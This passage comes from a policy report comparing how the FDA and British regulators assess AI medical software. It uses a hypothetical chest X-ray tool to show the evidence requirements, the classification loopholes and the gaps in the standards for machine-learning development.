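Sensitivity is harder to estimate for subgroups. Suppose 20 of the 200 collapsed lungs came from portable X-ray machines, which staff use at the bedside of very sick patients, and the tool flagged 18 of them. The sensitivity is still 90%, but the confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%, so the makers could not say whether their tool works as well on portable machines as on others. They would need about four times as many images to halve the width of the interval, and collecting them is expensive when the condition is uncommon.

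The interval also accounts only for chance variation in which images were sampled. It assumes that the test images resemble the ones the tool will be used on in practice. If most of the test images show a chest drain that the model has learned to spot, the interval can be narrow and still misleading, and adding more images from the same source would narrow it without correcting the problem.

#### The reader study

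A good result for the tool alone does not show that it helps radiologists. If they would have spotted the same 180 collapsed lungs without it, the tool adds only 80 false flags. They might also dismiss correct flags, or look less carefully at images the tool does not flag and so overlook some of the 20 collapsed lungs it missed.

A reader study tests the radiologist and the tool together. In a common design, a group of radiologists reads the same images twice, once with the tool and once without. The researchers leave several weeks between the sessions so that the radiologists forget the images, and vary the order so that practice does not favour one condition. They compare sensitivity, specificity and often reading time. The analysis has to allow for variation between radiologists as well as between patients, because a tool that helps the radiologists in the study may not help others.

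Detection software often needs a clinical performance assessment of this kind, according to RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence-based Software*, a textbook chapter for regulatory specialists. A company that leaves it out risks delay or an immediate finding that its product is not substantially equivalent. Software that only takes simple measurements may need only technical tests.

One weakness of reader studies is that they usually include a far higher proportion of diseased patients than a hospital would see, because otherwise they would need a huge number of images. In the worked example, one in five X-rays shows a collapsed lung, and radiologists who notice this may search harder than they would on an ordinary shift. They may also be more careful because they know somebody is checking their answers. The European study of ProScan avoided some of these problems by enrolling patients as they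 came in for the procedure, although doctors who knew they were in a trial may still have been unusually careful.

If the FDA is satisfied with this evidence, it sends the company a letter finding the tool substantially equivalent, and the company can start selling the tool.

### The quality system rule

The FDA also regulates how companies work. Its Quality Management System Regulation, in Part 820 of the agency's regulations, took effect on 2 February 2026. It replaced most of the old American text with ISO 13485:2016, an international standard for how device manufacturers run their businesses. Companies that make devices for sale in the United States must now follow the standard, wherever they are based.

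The standard requires a company to plan a device's development, record what the device must do, and then show that the design does it. The company must review the design at suitable stages, control later changes, and keep a file of the whole process. It must also carry out verification, which checks the product against its specifications, and validation, which checks that it meets users' needs in its intended use. The plans for both must include acceptance criteria and, where appropriate, statistical methods with a reason for the sample size.

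Under the last requirement, the makers of the X-ray tool would need a written plan for their 1,000-image test. The plan would have to explain why 200 collapsed lungs were enough and state what sensitivity they would accept. An FDA inspector could later ask to see the plan and check whether they had followed it.

The standard was not written for machine learning and does not define what a good plan contains. It has no rules on where training data should come from, how many experts should label an image, or how to keep training and test patients separate. A company could set a target of 80% sensitivity, justify it poorly and still meet it, and the inspector would have no agreed figure with which to challenge it. The FDA also does not normally inspect a company before clearing a 510(k).

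A clearance is limited evidence about the company behind a product. In October 2025 a petition on behalf of the AI company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to exempt some radiology software from 510(k) review under certain conditions. The FDA said the petition covered four types of device, including medical image analysers and software that moves urgent scans up the queue. It refused the request on 1 April 2026. *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the agency was concerned about variable performance, false results and the limits of monitoring after sale.

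In its refusal letter, the FDA also explained that holding a clearance "may not reflect that a manufacturer is proficient in" the processes used to develop the device (quoted in Carey, *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*). In other words, the FDA clears a product on the evidence about that product, and does not take a clearance as proof that the company knows how to build the next one. The agency published another notice on exempting these kinds of software in September 2026 (FDA, *CDRH New*, 2026).

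The letter encouraged companies to use the Q-Submission Program, which lets them ask the FDA questions before they apply. The makers of the X-ray tool could use it to ask whether 200 collapsed lungs are enough and how many hospitals they should come from. They might well get a useful answer, but the FDA would not publish it for other companies with the same question.

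## How an AI device reaches the market in Great Britain

The makers of the X-ray tool would have to send their test results to the FDA before selling it in the United States, but they would not send them to the MHRA before selling it in Great Britain. Instead, they would classify the tool themselves and, depending on its class, either pay an Approved Body to check their work or declare that the tool complies. Most companies do neither, because a product that already carries the EU's CE mark can go on sale without a British check.

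### A law built on a 1993 directive

*The Medical Devices Regulations 2002* put three EU directives into British law, as the MHRA explains in its main guidance on devices. The one that matters for most software is Directive 93/42, from 1993. The EU replaced it with the Medical Devices Regulation (EU MDR), which took effect in May 2021, but Britain had left the EU by then and kept the older rules. The 2002 Regulations leave much of the detail on classes, safety requirements and checks to the annexes of Directive 93/42 as they stood at the end of 2020, with some British amendments.

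The part of the directive most relevant to AI is a single sentence in Annex I, added in 2007. It requires makers to validate medical software "according to the state of the art", taking into account risk management and the principles of the software development lifecycle. It does not mention machine learning, training data or test data.

When the government consulted on software in 2021, 61% of the 172 people and organisations who answered the question wanted extra requirements for software, and the government agreed to add some. It decided against a separate legal requirement for AI and chose instead to explain in guidance how a general software requirement applies to AI (MHRA). The extra requirements are not yet law. *MHRA publishes draft regulations for medical device reform* (McAdams, 2026) reports that the draft Medical Devices (Amendment) Regulations 2026, which the government expects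 to bring into force in June 2027, leave the software provisions unchanged.

### What decides the class

A company first writes down the device's intended purpose, which determines its class under the criteria in Annex IX of the directive. *Classification of software as a medical device*, on NHS Scotland's Right Decisions site, explains that these criteria include how long a device stays in contact with the patient, how invasive it is and which part of the body it affects. They suit catheters and hip implants better than software that has no physical contact with the patient.

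All software counts as an "active" device, the directive's term for one that runs on a power source such as electricity. An active device is in Class IIa if its maker intends it to allow "direct diagnosis" of vital physiological processes, such as breathing. Under EU guidance on the old directive, a diagnosis is direct if the device makes it alone or supplies the decisive information. An active device is in Class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger, and in Class I if no other rule covers it.

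If the makers of the X-ray tool say that it detects collapsed lung, a doctor could reasonably treat a flag as decisive, so the tool is probably in Class IIa. If they instead sell the same model as a program that sorts the radiologist's queue, and state that the radiologist makes every diagnosis without its help, they could argue that it supplies no decisive information and belongs in Class I. The MHRA might disagree, since the program has to look for a disease to sort the queue, but the company makes the initial classification alone.

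If a manufacturer and its Approved Body disagree about a device's class, ministers settle the dispute. No Approved Body reviews a company's decision to put its own device in Class I, so a mistake may be discovered only if somebody complains or the MHRA investigates the product.

A queue-sorting tool can still harm patients. In the earlier example of 1,000 routine X-rays, the two patients whose collapsed lungs the tool missed would wait behind 116 flagged X-rays, most of them false alarms.

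This argument is harder to make under the EU's newer rules, which put software in Class IIa or higher if it provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The class rises further if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. The queue-sorting tool would probably need an outside check in the EU. In its 2022 response, the British government accepted that its software classes were out of line with those of other major regulators (MHRA).

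### The essential requirements and the company's file

Devices of every class must meet the essential requirements in Annex I. Many of these cover hazards such as infection, radiation and electric shock, which have little to do with a program on a hospital computer. The rest are very general. The benefits must outweigh the risks, the device must perform as its maker claims, and the maker must try to remove a risk through design before relying on a warning.

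The makers of the X-ray tool have a test result to support their claim of 90% sensitivity, but it is harder to say whether they validated the software according to the state of the art. If all 1,000 test images came from one hospital, an assessor might think that good practice now demands more, but would have no agreed document to cite. The company could answer, perhaps correctly, that its approach was common in the industry.

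The manufacturer collects its evidence in a technical file. The file describes the product and its intended purpose, and contains the risk analysis, design, test reports, label and instructions. The manufacturer must keep the file available for inspection for at least five years after making the last product.

The file also needs a clinical evaluation, in which the maker uses clinical data to argue that the device is safe and works in patients. Under *The Medical Devices Regulations 2002*, those data can come from clinical investigations of the device itself, reports of its use, or studies of a similar device, if the maker can show that the two are equivalent. The last option resembles the American predicate, and it is awkward for machine learning. Two models can do the same job with the same sensitivity but miss different patients, because their developers trained them on different images.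 A published study of one company's X-ray software is therefore weak evidence about another's, even if the two products have identical descriptions.

If the makers run their own clinical investigation, they have to notify the MHRA first. This is one of the few points before sale at which the agency might learn how a company is testing a model. A retrospective test on stored X-rays, like the one in this report's example, would not normally count as such an investigation.

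### Self-declaration in Class I

Under the MHRA's *Guidance on Class I medical devices*, the maker of a Class I device must check it against the essential requirements, carry out the clinical evaluation and prepare the technical file. The maker then draws up a declaration of conformity, which formally states that the device meets the regulations. It also puts the UKCA mark on the device and registers it with the MHRA. It must have a procedure for reviewing experience with the device after sale and correcting faults.

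Nobody outside the company has to read the file before sale. An Approved Body is involved only if the device is sterile or has a measuring function. If the queue-sorting tool also reported the width of the gap around a collapsed lung in millimetres, it might count as a measuring device, but the Approved Body would look only at the measurement.

Class I developers have legal duties, and a false declaration can lead to enforcement, but mistakes made in good faith can go unnoticed. For example, developers might accidentally put X-rays of the same patients in both the training and the test data, inflating the tool's measured sensitivity from 80% to 90%. They would believe the figure and sign the declaration honestly. A competent outsider could quickly find the error by asking how they had separated the patients.

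In 2025, NHS England required AI scribes to have Class I status. This requirement looks less reassuring because suppliers had to prepare a file and sign a declaration, but did not have to show the file to an Approved Body.

### What an Approved Body checks

For the higher classes, the manufacturer can choose between several procedures, which regulation 13 of *The Medical Devices Regulations 2002* lists by reference to the directive's annexes. The table shows the procedure based on the company's quality system, which suits software because there is little manufacturing to inspect.

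| Class | What the Approved Body examines before sale |
|---|---|
| I | Nothing, unless the device is sterile or has a measuring function |
| IIa | The quality system, and the technical file for at least one sample device in each subcategory |
| IIb | The quality system, and the technical file for at least one sample device in each generic group |
| III | The quality system, and the full design file for every device |

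An Approved Body does not necessarily examine every Class IIa model. If the X-ray tool were the company's only product, it would be the sample, and the assessor would read its test reports. For a company with ten similar image-reading products, the Approved Body might examine only one or two of the files in the first round. It is supposed to consider how new the technology is when it picks the sample, and it examines more files in later audits, so a new kind of model ought to attract attention. Still, some products will go on sale before anyone outside the company has read their test results.

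When an assessor does read the file, the outcome depends heavily on their judgement, because the directive sets no minimum accuracy or minimum number of test images. One Approved Body might accept a test on 200 cases of collapsed lung from a single hospital, and another might ask for a second site. An Approved Body that attracted manufacturers by being lenient would risk trouble with the MHRA, which audits all Approved Bodies, but the MHRA's auditors have no development standard to judge by either.

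Reed Smith blames the slow progress of the UKCA mark partly on a shortage of Approved Bodies, and warns that those bodies already have little spare capacity.

### Registration

Registration is the last step before sale. A manufacturer based outside the UK must first appoint a UK Responsible Person, someone based in the country who registers the device and takes on regulatory responsibility for it. *Medical devices FAQs*, by the law firm Brabners, lists what the MHRA asks for, including the manufacturer's name and address, the device's class, name and model, the Approved Body if there is one, and copies of any certificates or self-declarations. The list does not include test results, so the MHRA can tell from its register that a company has declared its X-ray software to be in Class I, but not how many X-rays the company tested it on.

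### Devices that carry the EU mark

More than 90% of the devices registered for use in Great Britain carry a CE mark, so the British procedure described above is the exception. The EU's counterparts to Approved Bodies, called notified bodies, check the devices that need an outside assessment. Under British law, CE-marked devices need no further review before sale.

This acceptance began as a temporary measure after Brexit, and the deadlines are still in the law. The MHRA's *Timelines for acceptance of CE marked medical devices in Great Britain (GB)* (2026) gives the main dates:

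- Companies can sell devices approved under the old EU directive until their certificates expire or until 30 June 2028, whichever comes first.
- They can sell devices that comply with the EU MDR until 30 June 2030.

On 21 October 2026 the government announced that it would accept devices that comply with the EU MDR indefinitely. It also intends to extend the deadline for devices under the old directive to the end of the EU's transition period, currently 31 December 2028. Both changes need legislation, which the MHRA hopes to have in place before June 2028, according to EconoTimes' *UK Plans Indefinite Recognition for Eligible CE-Marked Medical Devices* (2026). The UKCA route will stay open.

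The industry had asked for indefinite recognition. In Healthcare Today's *Government confirms indefinite recognition of CE-marked medical devices* (2026), a lawyer who advises health companies said that regulatory uncertainty since Brexit had affected business planning and funding. Of the 1,056 responses to the consultation, 608 supported indefinite acceptance of all the devices in question, 335 opposed it, and 102 preferred to limit it to devices whose British class is the same as their EU class or lower. Seven of the nine patient groups that responded opposed broad acceptance, and the government's response recorded concerns about safety oversight and accountability (EconoTimes).

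The concern about accountability is fair. The MHRA's consultation document, *Medical devices regulations* (2026), acknowledges that the agency has neither designated nor monitored the EU's notified bodies since Brexit. The MHRA also has no agreement with EU authorities for routinely sharing safety concerns. Indefinite acceptance of CE-marked devices replaces an earlier plan for a British Approved Body to carry out a shortened review of them.

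For AI software, though, the EU mark may well involve more scrutiny than the British one. The makers of the queue-sorting tool might be able to declare it Class I in Britain, but under the EU MDR they would probably need a notified body to assess it. If they got the CE mark first, British patients would benefit from a check that British law does not require. That benefit would end if the EU relaxed its software rule, because the change would also apply to CE-marked products sold in Britain.

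Some older software is exempt from both checks. A company that declared its product to be in Class I under the old directive before 26 May 2021 can keep placing it on the British market until 30 June 2028, provided that the newer EU rules would require a notified body to assess it (MHRA). The concession gives manufacturers time to move to the higher class. A model whose maker declared it compliant in 2020 may therefore still be on sale without any outside examination.

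Companies with CE-marked devices still have to register them with the MHRA and follow the British surveillance rules that took effect in June 2025.

### Checks before the NHS uses a product

A UKCA or CE mark allows a company to sell its product, but NHS buyers have further requirements. In England the main clinical safety standards are DCB0129, for manufacturers of health IT systems, and DCB0160, for the organisations that use them. Both apply to software whether or not it is a medical device, so they also cover an AI scribe that only summarises.

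Both standards require the organisation to appoint a Clinical Safety Officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management. The officer's team lists the ways the software could harm a patient, rates how severe and likely each one is, and records what it has done about them. The team produces a hazard log and a safety case, which sets out the reasons why the remaining risk is acceptable. The manufacturer does this for the product in general, and the hospital repeats it for its own wards.

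Neither standard has special rules for AI, so the team has to treat a model's errors like any other hazard. For the X-ray tool, one hazard would be a missed collapsed lung. Based on the test figures, this would happen about twice in every 1,000 routine X-rays. The team would ask what happens to those two patients, and the answer may depend on whether a radiologist reads every image within the hour or images wait overnight. But the estimate of two comes from the manufacturer's test, and the standards do not specify how to run such a test.

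Respondents to a government consultation on software asked the government to bring device law closer to these standards. The government refused because matching national NHS rules would have moved Britain away from other countries' device rules, but it promised to align the law and the standards where possible (MHRA). Manufacturers therefore prepare overlapping risk documents for two audiences.

The Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC) are a form that NHS buyers use to check digital products. Suppliers answer questions on clinical safety, data protection, cyber security, compatibility with other systems, and ease of use. The clinical safety part draws on the DCB0129 documents. The form is for digital products in general, from appointment apps to diagnostic software. None of its five areas covers how a company trained or tested a model, so the X-ray tool could pass even if its test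 set was poor.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies are worth using, comes closest to examining the model. In 2022 it updated its evidence standards framework for digital health technologies to cover AI. The framework covers whether the data behind a product represent the patients it is for, how much professional oversight the product needs, and whether its benefits have been shown in practice. The company and the buyer are also expected to agree on how they will track changes in performance. These checks would be useful for the X-ray tool, but the framework is voluntary, so a company can sell its product without following it.

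NICE also assesses some types of product itself, and its conclusions can be much more cautious than a product's regulatory mark would suggest. In September 2023 it concluded that the NHS needed more research before it could recommend AI software that analyses chest X-rays for signs of lung cancer in patients referred by their GPs. Centres already using the software could continue if they evaluated the results, and the companies could lawfully sell it throughout. NICE wanted to know whether the software improved care, which is harder to show than accuracy on a set of images.

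### Who examines the model, compared with the United States

The table compares two versions of the X-ray tool, with the same model inside and different claims on the label.

| Version of the tool | United States | Great Britain, UKCA mark | Great Britain, CE mark under the EU MDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks suspected collapsed lung for a radiologist | FDA staff review the test results | An Approved Body checks the quality system and a sample of files | A notified body does a similar check |
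| Only sorts the radiologist's queue | FDA staff review the test results | Possibly nobody outside the company | Probably a notified body |

The largest difference is in the second row. In April 2026, the FDA refused to exempt from 510(k) review a group of products including software that moves urgent scans up the queue. In Britain, the maker of similar software could argue that the product needs no outside review.

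When assessing the first version of a device, the FDA concentrates on the product, while an Approved Body concentrates on the company. A careless company with one good set of test results would probably have a better chance of approval in the United States. In Britain, a well-run company might get a weak model certified if the Approved Body sampled a different one of its products.

British rules are sometimes stricter than American ones. For example, an AI scribe that suggests diagnoses can be exempt from FDA review but counts as a medical device in Britain.

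The FDA also publishes summaries of the devices it authorises, which is why ProScan's test results are public. British law does not require a company or its Approved Body to publish anything similar for software like the X-ray tool. A hospital that wants to know how the tool was tested has to ask its makers and decide for itself whether the answer is good enough.

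## Principles, guidance and standards for building clinical AI

FDA reviewers and Approved Bodies have no settled document for judging the X-ray tool's test, but the tool's developers have plenty of guidance. *Validation framework for the use of AI in healthcare* (Sujan, Smith-Frazer and colleagues, 2023) described guidance scattered across hundreds of documents. An outsider could use very little of it to decide whether a company had done its work properly.

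### The comparison with medicines

The rules for medicines are more settled. Good manufacturing practice (GMP) governs how companies make a drug, and good clinical practice (GCP) governs how researchers run trials on people. Both start from general principles but also contain rules that an inspector can check one by one.

For example, US regulations require a company to keep a reserve sample from each batch of a drug, usually until a year after the batch expires. The sample must be at least twice the amount needed for most of the required tests, and an inspector can ask to see it. If a company breaks GMP, US law treats the drug as adulterated even if nothing is wrong with the drug itself. In Britain, a manufacturer needs a licence from the MHRA, which inspects the factory, and a qualified person must certify each batch before sale.

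Drug trial investigators must keep records that let an inspector trace a result back to individual patients. The FDA can bar investigators from testing new drugs if they break the rules repeatedly or deliberately. In Britain, running a drug trial in breach of good clinical practice (GCP) can be a criminal offence.

The comparison has limits. Neither GMP nor GCP sets how well a drug must work, and regulators decide that case by case. A drug factory must also make every tablet the same, whereas copies of a program are identical, so most of the risk in an AI device comes from how developers built and tested it. Device makers already have a counterpart to GMP, the quality system standard ISO 13485. GCP is the closer model for the X-ray tool because it governs how people produce evidence, but GCP for medicines does not cover a device company's test on 1,000 stored images.

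### The ten principles

The term "good machine learning practice" (GMLP) echoes those names, but it has few rules behind it. *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2021), issued jointly by the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada, sets out ten principles of a few sentences each. The three regulators described them as a foundation for developing good practice.

Under the principles on planning and design, developers should involve people with different kinds of expertise throughout the product's life and follow sound practices in software engineering, data management and cybersecurity. The model's design should suit the available data and the intended use, and guard against known problems such as overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its training data that do not hold elsewhere.

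Three principles cover the data. The patients in the datasets should represent the patients the device is for, and the test data should be independent of the training data. Developers should also use the best available methods to establish the correct answers, known as the reference standard. For the X-ray tool, the reference standard is the experts' judgement about which 200 images show a collapsed lung.

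Under the principles, manufacturers should test devices using statistically sound plans and clinically relevant conditions, and consider how the clinician and the software perform together. The remaining two principles apply once the device is in use. Users should get clear information, including how well the model works for different groups of patients, and manufacturers should monitor the model and control the risks of retraining it.

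In January 2025 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which the FDA, the MHRA and other regulators coordinate their policies, published its own version of the good machine learning practice principles. Al-Faruque and Mezher (2025) called the two sets "practically identical" in *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents*. The FDA's *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development* now refers readers to the IMDRF version.

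The revisions in the IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025) are small but mostly useful. The first principle now starts with the device's intended use. Under the new text, developers should document why they chose their reference standard, and consider whether users might rely on the device too much or misuse it in foreseeable ways. They should also do more external validation, meaning tests on data from elsewhere, when the risk is higher, though the text does not specify how much more.

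In both versions, the regulators invite standards bodies to work out the details, and in the 2025 text they describe the principles as a "call to action". They therefore did not present the principles as a finished standard, so it would be unfair to criticise the principles for not being one.

The IMDRF's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (April 2026) gives developers much more guidance. It advises companies to decide which patients and images to include before they collect or analyse the data. The data should represent different patients, hospitals and equipment, and companies should tell users if any group is under-represented. The draft also warns that "validation" has conflicting meanings. Machine-learning engineers often use the word for tuning a model during development, while device regulators use it for confirming that the product meets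 the requirements of its intended use. A claim that the X-ray tool was "validated on 1,000 images" could therefore mean either.

The draft does not set a minimum accuracy. The IMDRF lists factors that affect whether a result is good enough, such as how serious the condition is, whether later checks can catch errors and how directly the output leads to treatment. These factors conflict for the X-ray tool. A collapsed lung can kill, so a sensitivity of 90% might seem too low, but a radiologist reads every image and may catch what the tool misses. Two sensible people could consider every factor and still disagree about whether the tool should pass. The IMDRF also states that the framework is neither regulation nor guidance.

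### General device standards and their AI companions

Standards come mainly from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Most device software, with or without AI, relies on three of their standards. The FDA recognises or requires all three, and Britain kept versions of them on its list of designated standards after leaving the EU.

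ISO 13485, the quality systems standard, requires the makers of the X-ray tool to set a written target before they validate it, but lets them choose the target.

IEC 62304 covers how companies plan, write, test and maintain device software, and requires more work when a failure could cause more harm. An assessor could use it to check whether a company tested the code that loads an X-ray and displays a flag, but it does not specify which X-rays the company should use to test the model. The BSI's *Testing of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning-enabled Medical Devices* says that IEC 62304 already covers software testing well and that a new standard in preparation will add tests for the AI component.

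ISO 14971, the risk management standard, requires the manufacturer to identify what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how serious it is, reduce the risk and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The manufacturer must set criteria for that decision, which the standard does not supply. The makers of the X-ray tool would have to decide for themselves whether two missed collapsed lungs in every 1,000 routine X-rays are too many.

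Machine learning adds hazards that risk managers may not recognise, so the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), an American standards body, wrote a companion to ISO 14971 with the BSI. *Application of ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* (AAMI, 2023) is for people managing the risks of devices that use AI, and the BSI published a British version. The companion is based on a 2022 report that had become the first AI-related guidance recognised by the FDA, according to AAMI (2023).

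This work became international in June 2026 with ISO/TS 24971-2. In *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), NSF, a testing and certification organisation, praises the standard's table of hazards, which lists the events that could lead to each harm and possible ways to control the risk. But NSF found that the standard mentions sample size, the reliability of labels and the point at which falling performance needs action without explaining any of them in depth. NSF thinks a company could cite the standard at every step and still have a risk file that would not survive serious scrutiny.

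ISO's *Medical devices* (2026) excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI. NSF considers this boundary unclear because some products use a foundation model only to sort images into categories. A company with a product like DeepHealth's chest X-ray software might have to justify why the standard does or does not cover it.

### Standards written for AI

BS 30440, a British standard from 2023, comes closest to what an outside assessor would want. The BSI's *Champion safety and ethics* explains that the organisation wrote it because no standard for healthcare AI was "concretely auditable". The standard's 18 criteria, each with clauses an auditor can check, cover five phases from a product's conception to its monitoring in use. The developer documents its evidence, an external auditor assesses it, and products that pass can be certified. BSI (2023) suggests that hospitals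 could make certification a condition of purchase.

The standard covers all healthcare AI, including software that is not a medical device, such as tools for planning staff and resources. This makes it useful for products that neither regulator examines, like a scribe that only summarises. But a standard this broad can hardly set one minimum sensitivity for everything it covers, so the auditor still has to judge whether 90% is enough for collapsed lung. Sujan and colleagues, some of whom helped to write the standard, acknowledge that suppliers need to know how their model was designed, and that a company building on somebody else's language model may not be able to find out. BS 30440 is voluntary, and neither regulator appears to have given it formal status in device law.

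ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, sets requirements for how any organisation manages its AI work, not for the product itself. Under the standard, an organisation should define its data quality requirements and make sure its data meet them. A certificate would show that the makers of the X-ray tool have a system for managing AI, but not that the tool finds collapsed lungs. The standard does not appear to have a formal role in either country's device rules.

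In March 2026 the IEC published PAS 63621, a specification on data for AI devices. BSI presents it as the device sector's first unified framework on the subject. The IEC's *Artificial intelligence enabled medical devices* (2026) requires the manufacturer to define which characteristics of the data matter, set acceptance criteria for them, explain its reasons and check the data against the criteria. The manufacturer must also document how the data cover the intended patients and the places where doctors will use the device. The IEC adds in a note that the data for formal verification are separate from those used for training and tuning.

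This is an advance because an outsider could ask for each of those documents. But the company sets its own criteria, and the specification leaves requirements for particular types of device to other standards. It is also provisional, and the IEC withdraws such documents automatically after four years.

In February 2026 the FDA recognised an AAMI report on the cybersecurity of machine-learning devices, according to Arnett (2026). Its next update to the list of recognised standards, the *Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997* (2026), added 35 entries in August. Of these, 31 concerned dentistry, and the new specification on data and the new guidance on machine-learning risk were not included.

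Other standards are still in preparation:

- IEC 63450 covers the testing of AI components. The German standards body put a draft out for public comment from July to September 2026 (DIN's *Testing of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning-enabled Medical Devices* (2026)).
- IEC 63521 covers the process of evaluating a model's performance. The BSI's *Machine Learning-enabled Medical Device. Performance Evaluation Process* (2025) is a draft from May 2025.
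- IEC/IEEE 63685 covers surveillance after sale (IEC's *Post-market surveillance of machine learning-enabled medical devices*).
- IEC 63524 covers tests for software that analyses lung images, including chest X-rays.

IEC 63524 would apply directly to both versions of the X-ray tool. The draft in *Artificial Intelligence enabled Medical Devices* (2025), from the European electrical standards committee CENELEC, covers software that detects signs of disease and software that sorts patients by urgency. National committees had until 26 December 2025 to vote on it, and CENELEC lists a publication date of April 2027.

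The draft is specific about matters that other documents leave vague. For example, the manufacturer must define and document its matching rule, which determines when the tool's output counts as a hit, so an outsider could repeat the calculation. Suppose the X-ray tool also outlined the collapsed area, and its outline covered 100 square centimetres, the radiologist's covered 150 and the two overlapped by 75. The Dice coefficient, a common measure, doubles the overlap and divides it by the sum of the two areas, which gives 0.60. The Jaccard coefficient, another measure, divides the overlap by the total area that the two outlines cover together, which gives 0.43. If a hit required a score of at least 0.5, the outline would be a hit under Dice but a miss under Jaccard.

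### Could an outsider judge the X-ray tool?

The table shows whether an outsider with the company's files could use each document to judge if the company developed the X-ray tool properly.

| Document | Standing with the regulators | What the outsider could check | What would remain a judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMLP principles | Issued by both, not binding | Whether the makers addressed each topic | Whether they did enough |
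| ISO 13485 | Required by the FDA, designated in Britain | Whether a written plan set a target for the test | Whether the target was high enough |
| IEC 62304 | Recognised by the FDA, designated in Britain | Whether the makers tested the code against its requirements | Whether the test images were suitable |
| ISO 14971 | Recognised by the FDA, designated in Britain | Whether the makers considered missed cases | How many missed cases are acceptable |
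| AAMI/BS 34971 and ISO/TS 24971-2 | FDA recognised the 2022 forerunner | Whether the makers considered biased data and poor labels | How many images and labellers are enough |
| BS 30440 | No apparent formal status | Whether evidence exists for each of the 18 criteria | Whether the accuracy is enough for this use |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No apparent formal status | Whether the company has a system for managing AI | Whether this product works |
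| IEC PAS 63621 | Not in the FDA's August 2026 update | Whether the data met the company's own criteria | Whether the criteria were demanding enough |
| Draft IEC 63524 | Not yet published | How the makers counted hits and false flags | How far to rely on a text that may change |

A company that followed all the published documents would still have to make the most important choices itself. These choices can greatly change the tool's results, even if everyone acts honestly.

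Under the 2021 principles, for example, training and test datasets should be "appropriately independent", and developers should consider whether the two share patients, hospitals or ways of acquiring images. If half of the 200 positive test cases came from patients in the training data, and the tool flagged all 100 of those and 80 of the other 100, its measured sensitivity would be 90% instead of 80%. A good assessor would object to the overlap, but the word "appropriately" gives the company some room to argue.

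Labelling can have a similar effect. Suppose three radiologists label every image and a majority vote identifies the 200 positive cases. If the makers instead kept only the cases on which all three agreed, they might drop 30 difficult images, of which the tool had flagged 20. Its sensitivity would then rise from 90% (180 of 200) to 94% (160 of 170). Neither the principles nor the IMDRF's draft framework settles which method is right. The draft IEC 63524 recommends testing on images that experts have annotated consistently, which could favour the easier set if developers took it to mean leaving out disputed cases.

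The 2025 principles also leave the choice of test sites open. They ask for external validation in proportion to risk, so a company could reasonably think that one outside hospital was enough for a tool that assists a radiologist. The draft IEC 63524 instead asks manufacturers to compare their training data with the unfamiliar images the software will process in practice, and treats separate results for factors such as disease stage and scanning method as a key measure. Separate results could reveal a weakness on portable X-ray machines that the overall figure hides.

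### From a principle to a requirement

"Use representative data" is good advice, but it is hard to show that anyone has broken it. The makers of the X-ray tool might point out that their images came from men and women of all adult ages, and a critic might reply that the images all came from one teaching hospital. Both could cite the principle, because it does not specify which differences between patients or hospitals matter most, or how many cases of each kind are enough.

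By contrast, a hypothetical requirement might read, "The test set shall include images from at least three hospitals that supplied no training data, with at least 50 confirmed cases from each." An outsider could check this by counting the hospitals and confirmed cases in the file. A tool tested on images from only one hospital would fail the requirement, and any two assessors would agree.

A requirement can also be precise without specifying a quantity. "No patient shall have images in both the training and the test data" is easy to check against a list of patient identifiers. But a clause can use "shall" and still guarantee little. If it requires a company to define its acceptance criteria, an outsider can check only that the criteria exist, and a target of 60% would satisfy it.

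A pass mark is harder to write, but it can cover both accuracy and sample size. Suppose a standard required the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity to be at least 80%. The X-ray tool flagged 180 of 200 cases, so its interval starts at about 85% and it would pass. If the makers had tested only 40 cases and the tool had flagged 36, the sensitivity would still be 90%, but the interval would start at about 77% and the tool would fail. The makers would not need to argue with an assessor about whether 40 cases were enough.

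Someone would still have to choose the 80%, and fixed figures have drawbacks. A company could meet a three-hospital requirement without learning much if the hospitals used the same scanners and served similar patients. For a rare disease, 150 cases might be impossible to collect. Companies might also treat the minimum as the goal. But a standards committee would at least have to debate the figure with doctors and manufacturers before adopting it, whereas now each company can choose its own and explain it only to a reviewer.

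The IEC already uses wording that could reduce this problem. When it requires an activity "as appropriate", the manufacturer must do it unless it can document a justification for not doing so. With similar wording, a company testing a device for a rare disease could explain why it used 60 cases instead of 150. The assessor would only have to judge that one departure, which is much easier than deciding from scratch what a good test looks like.

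### What exactly is missing

Both the UK and the US have advice on building clinical AI, but neither has a final document, or set of documents, that a regulator has issued or formally recognised and that an outsider could use to check most AI devices. It would need to let the outsider tell whether the company had properly separated its data, labelled its cases, chosen its test sites and set its pass mark.

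Each existing document meets part of this description. The GMLP principles are final and both regulators support them, but they are too general to check against. The FDA's special controls for capsule endoscopy software are binding and fairly specific, but apply to only one type of device. The agency's January 2025 guidance covers AI devices in general and in far more detail, but it is still a draft.

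The gap in guidance is smaller for the X-ray tool than for most products. The FDA already has final guidance on radiology detection software, and IEC 63524 may follow in 2027. If the final standard kept the detail in the draft, the FDA recognised it and British ministers designated it, assessors in both countries could use the same test methods for the tool. A company building a sepsis alarm would still have no equivalent for its product, and would have to rely on the general standards that the IEC is drafting.

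## The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025

A company building a sepsis alarm would probably start with the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the most detailed general advice available. This 67-page draft guidance covers AI-enabled devices of every kind. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) quotes Troy Tazbaz, then director of the agency's Digital Health Center of Excellence, calling the guidance a "first point-of-reference" for specific recommendations on these devices.

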